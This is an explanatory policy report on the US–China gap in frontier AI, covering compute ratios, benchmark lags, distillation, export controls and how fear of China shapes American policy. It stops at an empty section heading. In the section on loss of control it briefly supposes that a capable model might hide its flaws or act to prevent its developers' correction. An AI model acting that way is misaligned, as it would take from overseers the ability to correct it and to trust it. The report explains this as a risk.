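# The US–China Power Imbalance and the Race to Build Frontier AI

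## The two countries and what they are competing to build

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones and slightly better models. Many people in those American companies and in Washington argue that the United States must keep or widen its lead, while the Chinese government has wanted first place since 2017. A good deal of AI policy now depends on whether this imbalance, and the fear of losing the lead or never catching up, makes both countries build faster and less carefully than they otherwise would.

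### Frontier models and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. Each model is a mathematical function that takes in text, images or computer code and produces text, images or code in response. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start at random values. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and a program measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Later, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems, and training adjusts the parameters to make successful approaches more likely.

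Frontier AI advances so quickly that a model can fall in the rankings without getting worse. The model from Moonshot, a Beijing startup, ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

Compute is the chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train and run models. A common rule of thumb gives the arithmetic needed for the first stage of training:

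C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of calculations, N the number of parameters, and D the number of text fragments in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of text, the formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ calculations. A modern AI chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which in practice achieves 40 percent of that, would need about 475 years to do them. Ten thousand such chips working together would need about 17 days. A developer without a large stock of advanced chips therefore has to train a smaller model, use less data or wait longer.

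Besides training models, AI developers use compute to run experiments, most of which produce nothing useful, and to answer customers' queries. A country with more compute can try more ideas at once and run more copies of its models. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* attributes recent progress to better algorithms and data as well as exponential growth in computing power since 2012. A better algorithm achieves the same ability with fewer calculations, so a country can be far behind in chips but much closer in models. The size of a country's lead therefore depends on whether it is measured in months of progress, test scores or compute.

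### How abilities spread

Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, lets a follower benefit from a leader's work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run, study and alter the model, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Chinese companies have released many of their best models this way. The Chinese government made open-source sharing a principle of its 2017 AI plan, and the Trump administration listed encouraging open-weight AI among its aims in 2025.

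Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives its model some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the expensive work that produced them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, and ABC News reported that the US government has accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation". Because distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, it helps a developer keep up much more than it helps one pull ahead.

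### What the developers expect to come next

Superintelligence, in the sense that matters for arguments about a race, is AI that outperforms the best human experts in nearly every field. Some American developers openly say it is their goal, and Meta put the word into the name of its AI division in 2025. The term has recently gained a much looser meaning. At their September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese governments agreed to refer to AI in general as "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). This looser meaning includes ordinary chatbots.

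One possible route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so progress accelerates. AI research consists largely of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. If a model does these things well, its developer can set thousands of copies to work on the next model, which will do them better still. The speed of such a loop is disputed, since experiments need chips however capable the researcher is, and the easier discoveries come first. But the loop could make a six-month lead matter beyond the commercial advantage it would bring in an ordinary product, because the lead might grow.

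Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and the developers can no longer correct them. This could happen because training rewards behavior that scores well, and a model may score well for reasons its developers neither wanted nor noticed. Developers can find the fault in a weak model and retrain it, but a sufficiently capable model might hide the fault or act to prevent the correction.

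Loss of control differs from misuse, in which a person uses a working system to cause harm. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned of one form of misuse, "hostile forces" using AI against the country's political security. The risk of misuse gives a government a reason to want control of the best systems. That reasoning does not apply to loss of control, because the leading country would probably face the problem first.

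### The developers and their governments

Private firms do most of the work in both countries. These are the main ones.

| Developer | Country | Model families | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Google | United States | Gemini | Demis Hassabis, head of its Google DeepMind laboratory |
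| Meta | United States | Llama, Muse | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | United States | Grok | Elon Musk, founder |
| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Liang Wenfeng, founder |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Eddie Wu, chief executive |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi | Yang Zhilin, founder |
| Zhipu (also Z.ai) | China | GLM | Zhang Peng, chief executive |

The record does not support treating the Chinese companies in this table as arms of the state. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) pointed out that Chinese technology giants had put a great deal of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets. The 2017 plan left companies to choose the technical direction and lead on commercial products, while the government kept responsibility for planning, policy support, security and regulation.

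But the same plan also called for concentrating national efforts on major projects and for moving research results and resources between civilian and military use. Chinese regulators also review public-facing AI services. Chinese founders can choose what to build, but they have much less freedom than American founders to refuse the government or criticize it in public.

The American government also has power over AI companies, so its system differs from China's in degree rather than in kind. It decides which chips can be exported, it can speed up or obstruct the building of data centers, and it is a large customer. The Trump administration describes its approach as creating the conditions for "private sector-led innovation", and the same policy promotes the use of AI throughout the Department of Defense. Companies also influence the government, as the membership of one commission in the chronology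 below illustrates.

### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summit

On July 20, 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

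In March 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence warned Congress and the White House in its *Final Report* that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission, and its fifteen members included executives of Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon (Axios, *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns*, 2021).

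On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls (legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad) on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Officials said the government now aimed to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022) traces the phrase to Jake Sullivan, then the national security advisor.

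In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost less than comparable American ones and unsettled stock markets around the world.

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its AI policy under the title "Winning the Race". The official summary of *America's AI Action Plan* begins by saying the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance", and *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) identifies China as the opponent.

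On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld it from general release and gave it to selected organizations so they could fix their own software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

On September 24, 2026, Trump hosted Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) counts the meeting as their second summit of the year. The two governments launched a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting serious incidents.

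### The causal claim

People who worry about race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to move faster and accept more risk because the other might get there first, read these events as a connected story. Set out in steps, the story is this:

1. A gap exists between American and Chinese frontier AI.
2. People who run companies and governments perceive the gap.
3. They fear it, the Americans because they might lose their advantage and the Chinese because of what the Americans might do with it.
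4. The fear changes policy and spending.
5. The rival reacts to those changes.
6. The whole process affects how safely developers build AI.

Each step sounds plausible, but the whole chain can still be unlikely. Someone who thinks each of the six steps is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of the whole chain at 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. A step can also be true only to a small degree, and people often mistake evidence for one step for evidence for the next. For example, a policy paper full of the word "race" is good evidence that its writers perceive a rivalry, but poor evidence that anyone spent more money because of it.

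Any of these links may fail. The gap may be large in compute but trivial in model quality, which makes it unclear which gap people are responding to. People's perception of the gap may also differ from what is measured. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence acknowledged in 2021 that the United States still had advantages in critical areas, but was alarmed by the trend. Some people may be sincerely afraid, while others may use fear as a convenient argument. For example, a company that wants quick permits for a data center has a strong reason to mention China.

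The fourth step is probably the hardest to establish, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another for customers and researchers, and might spend just as much if China had no AI industry. The fifth step is hard to establish for a similar reason. China announced its ambition to lead five years before the chip controls of 2022, so not everything it has done since is a reaction to them. There is better evidence that the US has reacted to China. When the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, announced the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), one of its senior officials cited China's aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. The two countries may also want different things from AI and not be running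 the same race. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), a Brookings podcast episode on their differing strategies, takes up this possibility.

The effect in the sixth step could go in either direction. A developer that fears a close rival may cut its testing short, while one with a comfortable lead could use some of it to be more cautious, or could keep pushing ahead. Even if one of the steps is wrong, that would not show that developers are careful, since competition among American companies could produce the same haste by itself. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement is consistent with more than one of these possibilities. The company held back its most capable model for safety reasons, and in the same document argued that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology".

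## How far ahead the United States is

The existence of a gap is the easiest step in the chain to check, but published figures for the American lead range from 3 percent to ninefold, mostly because they measure different things.

### The lag in months

Researchers express a lead in months by finding the date when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on December 3, 2026, using an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before.

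When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. Over the next 29 days it grew by 29 days, although Kimi itself did not change. A lag grows every day until the follower releases something better, so any single figure depends partly on when it is measured. Raschka avoids this problem by measuring lags at launch. By that measure, several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind, including DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95.

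According to the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones since January 2026 by an average of four months and 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Eight points is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Both Epoch AI and Raschka compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The comparison is a reasonable stand-in because Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, but it would miss a Chinese company that kept its best model's weights private.

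The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, compares the countries directly and finds a longer lag. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the leading American models. It used nine benchmarks (standard tests) in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, two of which had questions that developers could not have seen. In July, CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, a lag of roughly half a year. These findings call for some caution because CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead.

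Estimates from November 2026 are similar. The writer Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the American companies are six to nine months ahead. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

A lag in months does not show how much more the leading model can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) helps here, because it uses data from METR, an organization that measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla estimates that open models trail by 4.4 months on this measure, and that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The leader can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of

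2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag of 4.4 months would mean tasks 2.8 times as long. The difference in ability can therefore grow when progress speeds up, even if the lag in months stays the same.

### The 3 percent gap in test scores

In October 2026 the state newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that Chinese models had come within about 3 percent of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. The figure comes from Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, who published it on October 5. The Shanghai news site Guancha gives the underlying scores in *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026). On LiveBench, a public test of general problem-solving, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of the higher score.

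Lea put the gap at 15 percent early in the year and 9 percent in May, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put it at 6 percent in June, so the scores converged quickly. These percentages compare test scores. Comparing the points each model missed is equally correct but makes the gap look larger. DeepSeek missed 18.9 points and Anthropic 16.6, so DeepSeek missed 14 percent more. On the index Raschka used, the December gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 was 8 percent.

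Lea's comparison also rests on one model from each country and one test. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth in the world, and Chinese models held three of the top fifteen places. Lea warned that such rankings change.

### Compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio of total US compute to total Chinese compute at about 9 to 1. Wang puts it at about 7 to 1.

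Chip production is even more lopsided. Nvidia designs the leading American AI chips and Huawei the leading Chinese ones. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire estimated the total computing power of each company's chips by multiplying the number it was likely to make by the power of each chip. McGuire generously assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's chips would have 4 percent of the total computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. At half that production, McGuire's median case, the 2027 figure would be 1 percent.

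In this forecast, Huawei's share falls even though its production doubles, because Nvidia would be making more chips and much better ones. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027 if both companies keep to their published plans. More recently, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, or roughly 1 to 2 percent of the American total. David Feith cited this estimate in testimony of June 2026, published by the Hudson Institute, another think tank.

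A share of 4 percent implies a ratio of 25 to 1, much higher than the 9 to 1 ratio for total compute. The two differ because the production figures cover one year's output from two companies, whereas a country's compute includes chips it acquired earlier and chips it imported. Nvidia's output also includes chips sold outside the United States. American export controls keep China's total down, so the ratio depends heavily on what the US government lets China buy. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia sold China three million H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

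No single model gets a whole country's compute, because the compute is divided among companies and they use much of their share for other things. *Why America Wins*, a 2025 forecast by AI Futures Project, estimated that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Since the national ratio is 9 to 1, the Chinese developer's share of its country's compute would be 2.6 times the American developer's share of its own.

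The Chinese government could further narrow the gap between individual US and Chinese projects without any new chips by making companies pool the ones they have. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China holds 15 percent of the world's compute and puts two-thirds of it, or 10 percent of the world's total, into one national effort. That share would have equaled the top of the range for OpenAI.

### Money, electricity and people

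According to McGuire, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones in late 2025, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine by 2027. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned a little over $53 billion across three years, or about $18 billion a year. McGuire says Chinese companies spend less because they cannot get enough advanced chips to fill new data centers, so the spending gap is not a separate advantage from the American lead in chips.

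The difference in data center electricity use is small. ARI's *The Weakest Link* estimates that data centers used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2024 and 140 in China, a ratio of 1.3 to 1.7. Those totals include computers that run websites and store files, so they are a weak guide to how much electricity AI uses. They also measure consumption, and a country's capacity to supply more electricity may matter more later. McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

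McGuire also lists research talent. Wang stresses that American developers attract many of the world's best AI engineers, including Chinese ones, with higher salaries and more compute. Both claims can be true, since a country can train excellent researchers and lose some of them. But neither writer gives a ratio for talent like those for chips, and a count of researchers would miss how much compute each has for experiments.

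### Where China leads

China leads in open-weight models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one in December 2026, was 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's count, almost three months further back than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open models also tend to be cheaper. In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open model trailed the best closed one by three points on a common index, at 60 percent of the price. But the savings vary widely by task. CAISI compared the cost of running DeepSeek V4 with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53 percent below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41 percent above it.

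Low prices and free weights help Chinese models spread abroad, often on American equipment. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that the chips and cloud services in which the United States is strongest also give its competitors a platform.

China may also be ahead in using AI in factories and machines. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that open models are cheap enough to run across Chinese manufacturing, where their use generates data that no one else has. Companies can use the data to improve the next systems, and this cycle depends less and less on the most advanced chips. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) also reports Chinese strength in AI for the physical world, such as robotics.

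Chinese AI models are widely used but have not brought in much money. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Lea does not expect the Chinese AI industry to make a profit before perhaps 2030, because more than 1,100 language models compete for low-margin business. Wang considers revenue an American advantage that pays for talent.

### Why the measures disagree

When the best models approach the maximum score on a test, their scores can barely rise, so followers' scores get closer even if their underlying abilities don't. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, traced this by grouping tests into eras and setting the best result of each era at 100. On the first era's tests, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had a combined score of 75.7 and Meta's open Llama 2 had 39.9. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1, just short of the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The gap on those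 tests had almost disappeared, but the frontier developers were moving on to harder problems, which required new tests.

Developers can also tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, because the questions end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares 9 public benchmarks with 8 private ones, whose questions are new to the models. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. This helps explain why CAISI, which uses unseen questions, finds a longer lag than Epoch AI or Raschka. It also means that similar scores on public tests are weak evidence that China has caught up.

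These comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back, showed that a company's best model can be well ahead of its best public one, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached a given score earlier in private. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. If American companies hold theirs back longer, the public lag understates the American lead in development.

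Distillation shortens the lag without reducing the compute gap. In a May 2026 essay with two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urged the government to disrupt what it called distillation attacks by Chinese companies, as part of defending the American advantage in compute. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells the models that others would be copying, but the way distillation works doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In a separate analysis of how developers with little compute keep up, Epoch AI explains that a new technique narrows the gap only if it helps them more than it helps their richer competitors. If both sides benefit equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. Distillation meets this condition because it mainly helps followers.

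Finally, a model can match another's benchmark score and still be worse at practical tasks. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company claimed that it performed comparably to the best American models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), an interview with McGuire, contrasts this claim with a joint assessment by the American and British governments. CAISI reported that in this assessment Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get toward turning a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored higher than every earlier open-weight model but far lower than the leading American models.

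For many customers the difference will not matter. Mozilla found that open and closed models can both handle tasks of under eight hours, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work. It also predicts that closed developers will extend their lead where they can train directly on user feedback, which companies that release their weights mostly do not see.

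With these corrections, a fair estimate of China's lag in late 2026 is three to five months on public tests and six to nine months on unfamiliar problems. The 3 percent figure is accurate for LiveBench but is little help in estimating either lag.

### From compute to research speed

Compute and months of progress are connected through the speed of research. Parrack estimates that an edge of 3.5 to 1 between single developers gives research about 1.9 times as fast, if their models are equally capable. The usual way to express such a relationship is

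relative research speed = (compute ratio)^α

where α measures the returns to compute. If α is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed, and if α is 0, extra compute is useless. Parrack's two figures imply an α of ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5, or about 0.51. That is practically a square root, which would give 1.87. Under a square root, a developer needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

The returns are less than proportional because experiments run side by side cannot fully replace experiments run in sequence. Researchers often need to see one result before they know what to try next. How much less than proportional is uncertain, and the answer is sensitive to it:

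| Returns to compute (α) | Research speed with a 3.5 to 1 edge | Research speed with a 9 to 1 edge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.75 | 2.6 times | 5.2 times |
| 1 | 3.5 times | 9.0 times |

The right-hand column would apply only if each country ran all its compute as one project.

α may rise as AI takes over research, because compute would then supply labor as well as run experiments. Suppose research speed depends on the square root of experiment compute and the square root of labor. While people do the research and both sides have equally good staff, a compute edge helps only with experiments, so α is 0.5. Once AI systems do the research, the same edge also provides more researchers. If they work in parallel with diminishing returns, so that quadrupling their number helps only as much as doubling their speed, labor adds 0.5 × 0.5 to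 the exponent. Then α is 0.75, and a 3.5-to-1 compute edge makes research 2.6 times as fast.

This calculation assumes that labor can make up for a shortage of compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers the possibility that it mostly cannot, using a standard formula from economics:

Y = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, L is research labor, K is compute, and a is the weight given to labor. When ρ is negative, labor and compute are poor substitutes, so fixed compute limits the pace of progress no matter how many AI researchers a developer adds. The American edge can be illustrated with ρ = −1 and equal weights. If two developers each have one unit of labor, the one with 3.5 units of compute is only 1.6 times as fast as the one with a single unit, because limited labor slows it down. If both have practically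 unlimited AI labor, compute is the only constraint and the first developer is 3.5 times as fast. A compute edge would therefore be worth the most when AI can do the research by itself.

The record so far gives reason to doubt that a 1.9-fold speed advantage produces a growing lead. At that ratio, the follower needs a year to make the progress the leader makes in 6.3 months, so the lag should grow by 5.7 months every year. It should have grown by about ten months over the 22 months between the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and that of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, but in Raschka's data the lag at release fell from 130 days to 64. Perhaps extra compute increased speed by less than a square-root relationship implies, or a single US developer's advantage over a single Chinese one was smaller for much of that time. More likely, the leader's results reach the follower through published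 research and distillation about as fast as the leader's extra compute produces them.

### Which measure bears on which claim

Claims about who will first build a particular system, such as one that can do AI research unaided, depend on the lag in months. The lag between unreleased models matters most, and no outsider can measure it well. Test-score gaps mainly affect sales. A customer choosing between two models will care that the cheaper one is 3 percent worse, and Lea concluded that Chinese companies would gain market share.

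The compute ratio affects who can catch up and who can deploy more. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factories. A company with one factory can make a product as good as that of a company with ten, but it cannot make as many or try out as many new ones. Even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a Chinese developer with much less compute can train a competitive model, but it cannot run nearly as many copies.

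Parrack illustrates this with a case in which China puts half its compute into research and the United States matches that amount. If the United States starts with 9 units of compute to China's 1, it would have 8.5 left for running models and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four competing American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 14 to 1, still larger than the 9-to-1 ratio in total compute. So two countries with equally good models could differ more than tenfold in how much work those models do, and a country four months ahead could lose its lead to a rival with enough chips to work faster.

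## How fear of China becomes a reason to build faster

A gap between American and Chinese models affects American decisions only if someone notices it and uses it in an argument. This usually happens when a Chinese plan or model makes the news. Companies and officials describe it as a threat, then cite that threat to argue for a data center, a military contract or lighter regulation, for example.

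Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that soon after China released its 2017 AI plan, the defense consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race in a sponsored article. Also in 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch.

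Public spending on AI then rose. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, and the Pentagon's annual AI budget request rose from about $800 million that year to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had both urged the Pentagon to spend more because of China, won contracts worth up to $10 billion and $249 million respectively.

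### The Manhattan Project recommendation

In November 2024 USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The proposal, listed first in the commission's annual report, called for the United States to do what Altman had accused China of doing. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI projects priority for scarce supplies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who promoted the idea, also advised Palantir's chief executive.

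The original Manhattan Project began in 1942 because American leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Germany gave up its serious attempt that same year, but the Allies did not learn this until late 1944. By then the project employed more than 100,000 people, and it continued.

Congress did not fund an AGI program in the year after the recommendation. Trump used the same comparison in November 2025 for the Genesis Mission, which gives scientists AI tools and federal data but is not intended to build AGI.

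### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which worked through a problem in many written steps before answering. OpenAI had introduced this approach with o1 in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) points out that competitors learned from o1's release that the approach worked. DeepSeek followed only four months later. It charged about $2 per million fragments of text the model wrote, compared with $60 for o1. It said the final training run of the underlying model had cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases.

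On January 27 Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion of the company's value, then the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. Investors worried that AI might need far fewer expensive chips than they had assumed, while officials in Washington worried about China. Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry, and David Sacks, a venture investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News that the Chinese were catching up "very, very fast" (*China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*). Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to end AI collaboration with China, MRC Free Speech America (2025) reported, and several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices.

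The bigger decisions, however, came before the market fell on January 27. Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centers on January 14. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety on the day R1 came out. On January 21 Trump and Altman announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centers for OpenAI, and on January 23 Trump told officials to write an AI Action Plan. After the market fell, Sacks argued that R1 proved Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO". But the Republican platform had promised to revoke the order six months before R1 came out, so R1 could not have caused that decision, though an older fear of China may have contributed to it.

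### The AI Action Plan

The plan, released in July 2025, opens with a claim about a race for global dominance and then gives the reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster approval of AI infrastructure, less state regulation and more government purchases of AI, especially by the military. It also supports research into how models work and testing for national security risks. On the day of its release, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers.

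The plan compares the contest to the space race, which had an obvious finish, but it measures success by the size of an ecosystem, which has no such end point. Sacks has said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". Several of Biden's officials wanted instead to reach AGI before China. Selling advanced chips to China is foolish if the aim is to reach AGI first, but refusing to sell them may be foolish if the aim is market share.

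The same reasoning appears in military policy. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the integration of AI into various military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson quote this as an example of what the race argument can justify. The statement is unusually frank, since Hegseth acknowledged the safety risk and accepted it.

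### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped coding leaderboards within a day of its release in mid-July 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*. Moonshot itself conceded that the model was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Even so, the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*

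Investors reacted less than they had to R1. The Nasdaq fell by about 1 percent, according to Begeek's *Moonshot AI fait trembler la Silicon Valley avec Kimi K3* (2026), compared with 3 percent on January 27, 2025. The developers themselves were hurt more. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) reported that, by one market analyst's calculation, the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had publicly traded shares, fell by $314 billion.

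People drew different lessons from K3. Sacks blamed regulation, and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, asked why the United States was spending $1 trillion when China could do this with much less. Marcus's question suggests a reason to build less, so a Chinese success does not have to lead to more data centers.

Washington was also angrier than it had been about R1, partly at American companies. Sacks posted that "Woke lobotomized models are the enemy of American competitiveness" and criticized Anthropic in particular, according to Fortune (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable and had used banned Nvidia chips in Thailand. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) describes these accusations in detail. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts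 blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers said there was no evidence for the distillation claim.

Discussion after R1 was mostly about competing harder, but after K3 officials also asked how tightly to control access to American models and whether to restrict Chinese ones at home. The second question was awkward because, as CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) noted, many companies preferred the less powerful but cheaper Chinese models.

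Sacks's statements help show how much the size of the gap matters to the argument. A month before K3 came out, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported his warning against an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports his first reaction to the model. About a week later, after CAISI had tested K3, he said the panic over the model had to stop, according to *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (InternetUA, 2026).

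| Date | What Sacks said about the lead | What he concluded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to six months, and China is catching up very fast | Trump was right to revoke Biden's order |
| June 2026 | Six to nine months | Overregulation could lose the race |
| July 17, 2026 | K3 shows "how you lose the AI race" | Data center bans and advance approval of models are a mistake |
| By July 25, 2026 | American models are ahead, and further ahead counting unreleased ones | Light regulation is working |

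The July 25 assessment had good evidence behind it. Joint American and British tests had found K3 well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. But Sacks concluded that light regulation was best whether the American lead was small, large or apparently vanishing. He may sincerely believe this, but if so, his belief doesn't depend on how advanced Chinese AI is.

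### The argument against regulation

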